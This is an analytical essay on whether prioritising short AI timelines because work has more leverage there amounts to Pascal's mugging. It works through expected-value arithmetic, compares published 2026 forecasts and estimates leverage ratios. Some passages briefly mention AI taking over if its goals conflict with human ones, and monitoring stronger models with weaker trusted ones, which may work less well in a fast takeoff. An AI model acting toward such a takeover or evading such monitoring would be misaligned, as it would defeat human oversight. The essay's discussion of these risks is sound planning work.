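# Whether AI timeline leverage arguments are Pascalian

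## The leverage argument and the Pascalian objection to it

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by taking over if its goals conflict with human ones, or by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so people who want it to go well have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Some argue that effort should go mainly to worlds where it arrives soon, even if those are not the most likely, because work achieves more there. Critics compare this reasoning with Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in decision theory in which a stranger claims to offer a payoff so large that it outweighs the tiny probability of receiving it, and anyone who consistently follows the calculation hands over their wallet.

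### A choice between two projects

Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects. The first is a set of tests for dangerous behaviour in the AI models that companies sell today, which would be useful within a year but lose much of its use as the models change. The second is a new research group, which would produce little at first and do its best work in about ten years. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the group will come too late. If it arrives in fifteen, the group will have had time to do its best work, but most of the tests will be out of date.

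Which project is better depends partly on the researcher's timelines, a probability distribution over when transformative AI, or another named milestone, arrives. Short timelines are the worlds in which the milestone comes within about three years. The choice of milestone matters as much as the date. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the full automation of AI research and development as its milestone. In its short scenario, this happens by the end of 2027. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) considers AI that transforms the world more generally, and warns against reducing the distribution to a single year.

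The standard way to compare options under uncertainty is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50, and declining it is worth nothing, so someone who maximises expected value takes it.

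The researcher can do the same calculation. Assume there are only two possible worlds, one where transformative AI comes soon and one where it comes later. The figures here are invented, and useful work is counted in arbitrary units.

| | AI comes soon (20%) | AI comes later (80%) | Expected useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for today's models | 10 | 4 | 5.2 |
| New research group | 0 | 9 | 7.2 |

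On these numbers the research group comes out ahead. But the calculation counts a unit of work as equally valuable in both worlds, which people who make the leverage argument dispute. Leverage is the expected good that a unit of work does, conditional on a particular timeline. Forethought defines the word in nearly the same way and strictly separates it from the probability of the timeline. The leverage ratio is leverage in short timelines divided by leverage in longer ones. With a ratio of 3, the expected value of the tests is 0.2 × 3 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 × 4 = 9.2, while the group's stays at 7.2. The tests are then the better choice, even though the odds are still four to one against AI coming soon. The choice flips at a ratio of 2, so a fairly modest disagreement about leverage can determine what the researcher does next year.

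In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney complains that people have argued at length about which timelines are likely but much less about where they can have more impact. If AI comes soon, few people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each contributes more, and the systems to prepare for will resemble today's. If it comes late, people who are junior today will hold senior posts, and work that has to happen in a fixed order, such as some international agreements, will have had time to finish. Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger. Forethought concludes that the answer varies with the kind of work. Outreach to school and university students, for instance, looks much less valuable if automation arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045, while detailed plans that use existing techniques look most valuable if it arrives in 2027. A single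 leverage ratio for all work on AI risk is therefore a simplification, but it helps show how the argument works.

The general rule behind the sum gives each world a decision weight. For a world *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and leverage *L*ᵢ, the weight is

*w*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*L*ⱼ

where the sum in the denominator runs over every world under consideration, so that the weights add up to 100%. The leverage argument is the argument that people should divide their attention by these weights and not by bare probabilities. In the researcher's case, short timelines have a probability of 20% and leverage 3, and the alternative has a probability of 80% and leverage 1. The products are 0.6 and 0.8, and short timelines get 0.6 / 1.4, or 43% of the weight. The researcher still believes that AI will probably come later. The 43% measures how much the early world should count in the choice, which is a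 different thing from how likely it is.

With two worlds, multiplying the odds by the leverage ratio gives the same answer more quickly. Odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by a ratio of 3, become 3 to 4. Short timelines therefore get more than half the weight only if the ratio exceeds (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is 4 when the probability is 20% and 99 when it is 1%. The rule has no built-in preference for early dates. If work did three times as much good in the later world, the 20% world would keep only 8% of the weight, and by the same reasoning the researcher would choose the long project with more confidence than before.

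Suppose one world has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ (one in ten billion) and leverage of 10¹² (a trillion), while the alternative has leverage 1. Probability times leverage is 100 for the improbable world and just under 1 for the alternative. The improbable world therefore gets 99% of the weight, and a person who follows the formula should spend nearly all their effort on something that almost certainly will not happen. The formula treats this case the same way as the researcher's, and critics of the leverage argument suspect that there is no other difference between the two.

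### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The suspicion is named after Blaise Pascal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes his wager as an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps to believe. In the modern version that Hájek and Jackson set out, a person who wagers for God gets an infinite reward if God exists and a finite outcome if not. A person who declines gets a finite outcome either way. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so wagering for God has infinite expected value however unlikely God's existence is.

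Any positive probability of an infinite reward gives an infinite expected value, which Hájek and Jackson call the swamping effect of infinity. Someone who resolves to wager only if they win a lottery with a million tickets therefore also has an infinite expected value, so the argument fails to show that wagering outright is best. Making the reward finite does not entirely remove the difficulty, because a large finite reward can also outweigh a small probability. In any finite group of people who each give God's existence some positive probability, a large enough finite reward will persuade even the person who gives it the lowest.

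Yudkowsky (2007) named the finite problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a certain number of people. The number is so large that Yudkowsky needs special notation for it. Even a tower of exponents of three with more than seven trillion layers falls far short of it. Yudkowsky had in mind a reasoner that gives a hypothesis a higher probability the shorter the computer program needed to describe it. A short program can specify an immense number, so the lives at stake in a threat can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. Multiplying the stranger's number by a fraction with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters would leave it practically unchanged. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than conclude that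 one should pay, and he left the problem open. He worried chiefly about a machine that would follow such a calculation wherever it led.

Philosophers usually discuss the version in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal allows a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would come back the next day with ten times the wallet's contents, so the mugger offers two thousand times the contents. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger has that much money, and he finds larger promises less believable. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion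 (10¹⁸) happy days, which at that probability have an expected value of 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Bostrom's Pascal tells the mugger that he values two happy days exactly twice as much as one, without any upper limit, and that he is not averse to risk. Anyone who maximises expected value on those terms accepts what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, a large enough payoff at that probability is better. If the sure good is worth *x* and the probability is *p*, the payoff must be worth more than *x*/*p*. Hájek and Jackson compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving a billion, which has an expected value of 100,000 lives. Many people think fanaticism is absurd, but some philosophers defend it because they think the alternatives are worse.

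### What makes a case Pascalian

People now apply the label to much more than Bostrom's original mugging case. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay on Yudkowsky's problem, sets aside as a bastardised usage its application to any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* reports that readers dismissed an argument about insect suffering as a mugging, although it started from a 10% chance that insects feel intense pain. A usage that covers 10% risks would also cover most of insurance and a good deal of medicine. In the narrower, more useful sense, an argument is Pascalian when its conclusion depends on the size of the stakes outweighing a tiny probability.

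Writers who reserve "Pascalian" for genuine cases choose examples with probabilities far smaller than those in ordinary life. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* uses a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving a future that holds septillions of beings. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* uses a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a payoff of 10⁴⁰, and treats one-in-a-million risks as the sort that people routinely insure against. Philosophers who would ignore probabilities below some threshold disagree about where to put it, but the 20% in the researcher's example is above every proposed threshold, and 10⁻¹⁰ is below many of them.

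A second mark of a Pascalian case is that the argument for acting depends entirely on the size of the stakes. One can test for this by setting leverage to 1 in every scenario and seeing how much weight each keeps. Short timelines with a probability of 20% keep 20% of the weight, which is enough for some people to prepare for them, while the world with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ keeps one part in ten billion.

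The remaining mark of a Pascalian argument is that its conclusion barely changes when the probability falls a thousandfold. In an ordinary decision, such a fall changes the conclusion, as the top row of this table shows. The other two rows are harder to interpret.

| Probability and leverage of the world | Its weight | Its weight if the probability falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, leverage 3 | 43% | 0.06% |
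| 10⁻¹⁰, leverage 10¹² | 99% | 9% |
| 10⁻¹⁰, leverage 10¹⁸ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The conclusion is insensitive to the probability with leverage of 10¹⁸, as it is with the number in Yudkowsky's threat, but not with leverage of 10¹² or in Bostrom's bargain. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel in which a friend tries to talk Pascal out of further losses, points out that the deal is good at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ but bad at 10⁻¹⁹, where the promised days are worth a tenth of a day in expectation and losing the wallet is still as bad as losing a whole day. The mugger avoids this problem by asking for the probability before he names the reward. Had Pascal said 10⁻¹⁹, the mugger would have promised a thousand times as many days, which is no harder to do. So the conclusion can be insensitive to the probability either because the payoff is so large that it leaves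 room for enormous errors, or because no evidence limits the payoff, so that it can be raised to offset any doubt.

A Pascalian mugging can rest entirely on plausible premises, so the leverage argument has to be defended on its numbers, not just on the grounds that AI is a real technology and magic is not. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a paper by Balfour, sets the mugging in a present-day pub, where a stranger suggests that Pascal's descendant buy him a pint. The stranger claims no magical powers. He relies on plausible facts about how long humanity's future might be, and on the minute but realistic chance that an everyday action could affect it.

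### Three objections under one name

People who call the leverage argument Pascalian may object that AI is too unlikely to come soon, that one person is too unlikely to matter, or that the leverage figures are guesses with no upper limit. These objections need separate tests, because answering one does not answer the others.

The simplest Pascalian objection is about *p*, the probability of short timelines. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that AI safety deserves concern because there is at least a 1% chance that artificial superintelligence arrives within five years, and humanity might not long survive its arrival. Readers who find even 1% generous, and who suspect that the threat of extinction is making up for the low probability, will find this argument Pascalian. Their disagreement can be examined through forecasts and the evidence behind them. The value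 of *p* matters a good deal. At a leverage ratio of 3, short timelines get 43% of the weight if their probability is 20%, 14% if it is 5%, and 3% if it is 1%.

Someone can accept a high probability of AI coming soon and still call the work Pascalian, because they think one more researcher is very unlikely to change anything. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that what matters is the difference-making probability, which is the probability that an outcome turns out well because of an action and would not have done so without it. (P(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In Thornley's example, everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send all people to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think it absurdly unlikely that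 he can. He replies that this cannot be a mugging, since the outcome he promises to avert has a probability of 50%. His reply fails because a 50% chance of hell is no evidence that giving him your wallet would prevent it.

That number is one factor in leverage, *L* = *q* × *V*, where *q* is the probability of making a difference in a given world and *V* is the value at stake there. Suppose *q* is three in a million if AI comes soon and one in a million if it comes later, with equal value at stake. The leverage ratio is 3, and at a probability of 20% short timelines get 43% of the weight, as before. Dividing both values of *q* by a billion leaves the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the ratio of leverage between worlds. An objector who thinks a single career is too unlikely to matter therefore has a case against work on AI risk on any timeline, long or short. Testing that case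 requires estimating how one person's work could change the outcome, including the chance of making it worse.

One objection is that the leverage ratio is guesswork. Nobody observes leverage directly. People estimate it from how few others are working on a problem, how well they can target their own work, and how much risk there is to remove, and they can raise any of these estimates without an observation to contradict them. For any probability *p*, a leverage ratio of 100/*p* gives the improbable world at least 99% of the weight, so someone who chooses the ratio after hearing the probability can reach any conclusion they like, as Bostrom's mugger does. Leverage claims for long timelines can be abused in the same way, since decades of compounding growth in money, researchers and influence can also produce a large multiplier.

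A Pascalian argument need not be made in bad faith. Russell separates two problems that muggings combine. The first is a problem of principle. The standard theory of rational choice tells people to make sacrifices for a minute chance of benefit whenever the benefit is large enough, and allowing for errors in the estimates changes how large it must be without removing the problem. The second is practical, because people who are honestly trying to work out how much good they can do estimate very small probabilities badly. A leverage ratio can have either problem. To avoid both, it must be limited by something other than the arguer's imagination, and the choice it supports must still hold after allowing for errors of the size that people actually make.

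## Estimating the probability that transformative AI comes soon

Published forecasts are enough to check the simplest Pascalian objection, which is that transformative AI is too unlikely to come soon for anyone to plan around it. The leverage argument depends on the probability of early arrival, especially in the next two to five years. People usually quote a forecast's median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, but a forecaster with a late median can still think early arrival fairly likely.

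### Forecasts for the next few years

Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over the work of improving AI, and he has some of the shortest timelines of any prominent forecaster. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, the most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away.

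Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years, so he gives about a 10% chance of arrival within three years. He gives about a 20% chance within five.

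Other forecasters use different milestones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecasts the full automation of AI research and development, as Forethought does. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives figures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The figures come from Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of nearly 2,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round of a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and,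 separately, when every occupation would become fully automatable.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Early part of the forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 (in Ord) | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% within a year, 27% by 2028 | 2030 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years | About 2031 |
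| Halstead, August 2026 (in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Before 2030 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 (in TechBullion) | AGI | 25% by 2029 | 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 10% within 3 years, about 20% within 5 | 2038 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | Machines better than humans at every task | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
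| The same survey | Every occupation fully automatable | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake, because an automated coder could exist for years before AI changed civilisation. To turn an estimate for the first milestone into one for the second, a reader has to multiply it by the chance that the second follows within the same period. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 25%, and thinks automated research would have a 50% chance of transforming the world within the same 2.5 years, arrives at 12.5%, which is close to Ord's figure.

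### How the forecasts changed during 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from data published by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete. The two forecasters had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but lowered their estimates to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). In August their timelines became only slightly shorter, and according to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo's probability of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%.

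The next revision, on 10 November, was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their biggest reason was a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%.

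There are reasons to discount the new range somewhat. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case AI would account for a factor of little more than 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry, warn that their modelling may contain errors, and could not determine why the earlier model had gone wrong. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If there is a 30% chance that a slowdown would push the milestone past the end of 2027, the range falls to about 25–46%.

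Figures from AI companies are consistent with rapid progress. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase as of November, and says OpenAI uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development while people supervised it only at a high level, up from 1% in March. These figures are self-reported, and writing most of the code is very different from deciding which ideas are worth trying. The second paper notes that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. It still concludes that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated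 within a few years.

### Why a late median leaves room for early arrival

A median doesn't show how the probability before it is spread. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, but they gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, just four years later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the next round of the survey, which was published in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. The median had moved to 2042, while the median for the automation of all occupations was 2098.

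The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports a late median. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting competitions or similar exercises. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

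The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall probability of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. (The product is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not describe any one person's view.)

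If that 20% were spread evenly over the 13 years to 2039, about 4.6% would fall in the next three years. If the yearly probability instead started at zero and rose steadily, about 1% would. Both figures are well below Ord's 10%, but some of the gap comes from the definition. AI could take over AI research, or become dangerous, before it beat strong professionals in every office job and before half of the panel agreed that it had.

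Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and that uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounted for the rest. A median hides this disagreement. If one expert in five gave early arrival a 20% chance and the others gave it none, the median would be zero and the average 4%.

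The panel's 23% figure for a "rapid" scenario by 2030 is an expected share of votes, so it cannot serve as the panel's probability of transformative AI by then. *Introducing LEAP* presents it as the average expert's estimate of the chance of that scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose it gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everybody will.

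### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can begin with the extrapolations behind the shortest timelines. The August update contains a simple model of when an automated coder will arrive. Call the factor by which AI speeds up programmers *u*, and suppose that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months until the speed-up reaches the level *U* of an automated coder. The wait is then

*T* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

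Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. These imply a wait of about 21 months, until spring 2028. But METR had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought were biased downward because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Using 1.04 as the current speed-up lengthens the wait to 44 months, and also raising the doubling time to 10 months lengthens it to more than seven years. The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential up to a speed-up that nobody has observed.

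Greenblatt once thought the trend was too slow to bring full automation of AI research before 2028. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that this would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Sceptics can add that measured trends cover what is easy to measure. In the August update, overall progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but the estimated speed-up of AI research lagged much further behind the scenario than the other indicators did.

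The choice of milestone also makes surveys hard to interpret. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. On that definition, 22.3% of the researchers thought that AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If nearly a quarter of researchers think that AGI is here and civilisation has not visibly changed, a high probability of "AGI by 2029" may be weak evidence about transformative AI. The AI Impacts surveys have a similar weakness. Their latest medians for automating every task and automating every occupation are 56 years apart, although the two milestones sound almost equivalent. AI Impacts' *How should we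 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and showing the spread of individual responses.

Ord accepts that the terms are vague but still thinks they are useful. He argues that hikers who see a cloud on a distant mountain can plan for poor visibility, even if they will later disagree about when they entered the cloud. This comparison supports using rough milestones to plan ahead, but not treating forecasts for different milestones as interchangeable.

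Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than his own reading of the data suggested, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In April the AI Futures Project gave some weight to the views of company researchers who expected automated AI research soon. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked prominent forecasters and found that only one moved his timelines earlier during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did so. Shared evidence could explain this as well as imitation could, but either way the forecasters' errors will tend to be correlated. If the errors of ten forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. So similar dates from many well-known forecasters should count for much less than their number suggests.

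Recent forecasting results make it harder to dismiss short timelines by citing a panel of cautious forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A sceptic can therefore accept the benchmark results and still argue that AI with high scores is far from transforming the world.

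### How low a careful sceptic can go

Ord responds to this disagreement by adopting a broad distribution. He argues that informed people with different expertise disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, since that would mean thinking it very unlikely that one's peers see more clearly. Many of those peers have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, for example, runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. The argument counts equally against confidence in an early date and near-certainty that AI will not come early. Ord compares a minister who picks whichever date is convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it will not.

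The same idea sets a minimum for a sceptic's probability. Let *c* be the chance that forecasters like Ord are roughly right, and *q* the probability they give to early arrival. The sceptic's own probability must be at least *c* × *q*, even if they think early arrival impossible in every other case. If *c* and *q* are both 10%, the minimum is 1%. With the same *q*, a sceptic can only reach one in a million if *c* is no more than one in 100,000. The sceptics' arguments don't support that much confidence that the forecasters are wrong. Unreliable extrapolations are a reason to lower *c* to perhaps a third or a tenth, and correlated errors are a reason not to raise it merely because many people agree.

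A mugger could make the same argument by announcing a high probability that he has the powers he claims and asking for a small share of trust. The sceptic can refuse because *c* should depend on evidence of reliability, and a stranger in an alley has no track record and no evidence that others can examine. AI forecasters have published dated predictions that people can score, and they revise their estimates in both directions when the data change. Their record is mixed, which supports moderate trust but not trust as low as one in 100,000.

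Someone who distrusts every forecaster could estimate the probability from history alone. Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without producing transformative AI. Given that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a probability of 3/74, or about 4%, for the next three years. The rule starts by treating every possible value of the yearly probability as equally likely, which favours early arrival, so a sceptic might reasonably cut the estimate several-fold, which would still leave it near 1%.

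A careful sceptic's probability of transformative AI within three years therefore seems to be between a few tenths of a percent and 5%, far below Kokotajlo's figure. With a probability of 1% and a leverage ratio of 3, short timelines get so little weight that the sceptic can reject a heavy focus on them by ordinary arithmetic, without any special rule for tiny probabilities. But 1% is ten thousand times larger than the one-in-a-million risks that people insure against.

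### Where the probability becomes tiny

The probability that transformative AI arrives within a given period shrinks as the period gets shorter. Ord's 10% over three years, spread evenly, comes to about 0.3% a month and less than one in 10,000 for any given day. On his view, the near-term figures are probably lower, because the chance should rise as AI improves. Kokotajlo's 10% within a year averages less than 1% a month. In early 2026, according to TechBullion, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2027. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is higher, at 35–65% for the period up to the end of 2027, which averages about 2.5–5% a month. Someone who does not share that forecast but urges people to drop everything because AI may transform the world before the spring is relying on a probability of roughly 1% on Ord's figures or 3% on Kokotajlo's.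 The probability of arrival within days is tiny, so the argument for acting on it depends heavily on the leverage claimed for those days.

Adding detail to a scenario reduces its probability even faster. A scenario with ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, has about one chance in 1,000 of being entirely right, and one with twenty has about one in a million. *AI 2027* gives dates, a pace of progress and a sequence of moves by governments. By August 2026 its authors had recorded misses, including their expectation that China would consolidate its AI projects by the middle of the year, which had apparently not happened. These misses are weak evidence about whether transformative AI will come soon, because the probability of early arrival is the sum over every route to it, including the many that nobody has written down.

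The probability that transformative AI comes soon affects how narrow a plan a researcher can safely choose. Suppose that probability is 20%. A set of tests might be useful only if a particular company is in the lead (40%), uses today's training methods (50%) and agrees to run them (25%). If those chances are independent, the tests matter in 1% of possible futures. Tests that any leading company could run on any likely system would matter in most of the 20% of futures where AI comes soon.

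## Estimating how much more work achieves if AI comes soon

How much good such tests would do in those futures is a separate question, which people have estimated from general reasons and a few rough calculations. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, Daniel Kokotajlo (posting as kokotajlod, 2020) asked an online forum which reasons should push people toward one kind of plan or the other. He and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities as their timelines shortened, and were very unsure which considerations mattered most. The list of reasons has grown since then, and it still includes some in favor of each kind of plan.

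### Reasons to expect more leverage if AI comes soon

People who favour short timelines usually begin with neglectedness, meaning that few other people will have had time to help. A rough calculation gives some idea of its effect. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk, at 10–25% a year. If the field grew at that rate from 2027 to 2035, it would become between 2.1 and 6 times as large. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly a funder should spend money on AI safety. They guessed that doubling the spending on research makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast, which corresponds to output rising with spending to the power 0.3. On this curve, an extra unit of work in the 2027 field achieves about 1.7 times as much as it would in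 a field 2.1 times as large, and about 3.5 times as much as it would in a field six times as large.

So neglectedness alone might produce a leverage ratio of about 2 or 3. But the exponent is a guess on which Cook spent "at least five minutes", with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.6, and the field could grow much faster than it has so far. If governments became alarmed and the field became a hundred times as large by 2035, the same curve would give a ratio of 25. The field could also shrink. One reply to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* suggests that AI safety would be most crowded on medium timelines. On very long timelines, AI progress would have stalled for years, people would have stopped thinking about the subject, and the public might remember those who had worked on it as failed prophets.

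Work also achieves more if AI comes soon because the near future is easier to predict. Someone who assumes that transformative AI will arrive within three years can make a good guess at which companies will build it, with what methods and under which political leaders. Many people in AI safety already work at those companies or collaborate with them, which gives them influence that Forethought expects to shrink if governments take over AI development or the leading projects move to China. Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence over AI developers halves in value about every 2.8 years. At that rate, a contact made in 2026 would be worth about a tenth as much by 2035.

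Ryan Greenblatt adds that short timelines are riskier and that most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds. Short timelines tend to go with a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly once it has automated its own development. The most workable ways of preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and Forethought thinks these methods would work less well if capabilities jumped. Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that short timelines are riskier, which is that today's models absorb a good deal about human values from human writing, and AI that arrived in 2027 would very probably be of this kind. Delaney makes a related argument, called firefighting, that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, and the typical disaster might happen in a world at the 20th percentile of the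 timelines distribution.

Whether a riskier world offers more leverage depends on how bad the odds are. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the probability of success *Q* follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness *S* increases:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *l* sets how steep the curve is, and *S*₀ is the level of preparedness at which success and failure are equally likely. A little extra preparedness raises *Q* by an amount proportional to *Q*(1 − *Q*), which is largest when *Q* is 50%. Suppose the probability of success is 50% if AI comes soon and 90% if it comes later. Then *Q*(1 − *Q*) is 0.25 if AI comes soon and 0.09 if it comes later, so the same extra preparedness helps 2.8 times as much if AI comes soon. If the probabilities are instead 5% and 50%, the values are 0.0475 and 0.25, and the extra preparedness helps about five times as much if AI comes later. Delaney calls the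 second case "playing to your outs", after card players who assume they will draw the card they need because they lose otherwise. An optimist and a pessimist who agree that short timelines are riskier can therefore disagree about which timeline to prioritize.

Finally, preparation for early AI has to happen before it arrives. Suppose a team knows that transformative AI will come either in two years (20%) or in ten (80%), that success is worth the same in both worlds, and that each doubling of the years spent preparing for a world adds the same amount of value. Over ten years, the team does best by spending two years on the early world and eight on the late one. The two years have to come first, so the team should begin by working only on the early world, despite its 20% probability. This argument fails for work that has to start early to finish at all. Delaney calls the advantage of preparing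 for short timelines first option value, since people can switch from short-timeline to long-timeline plans more easily than the reverse, but he makes an exception for community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

### Reasons to expect more leverage if AI comes later

Growth in the field makes an hour of work less valuable later, but it affects money differently because a funder can invest a dollar in 2027 and spend the proceeds in 2035. If the investment grows as fast as the field, the dollar becomes 2.1 to 6 dollars. Each of those achieves 1.7 to 3.5 times less than a dollar spent in 2027, so together they achieve 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as the original dollar would have. Researchers cannot store their hours, but junior researchers gain seniority, which Delaney counts in favour of long timelines.

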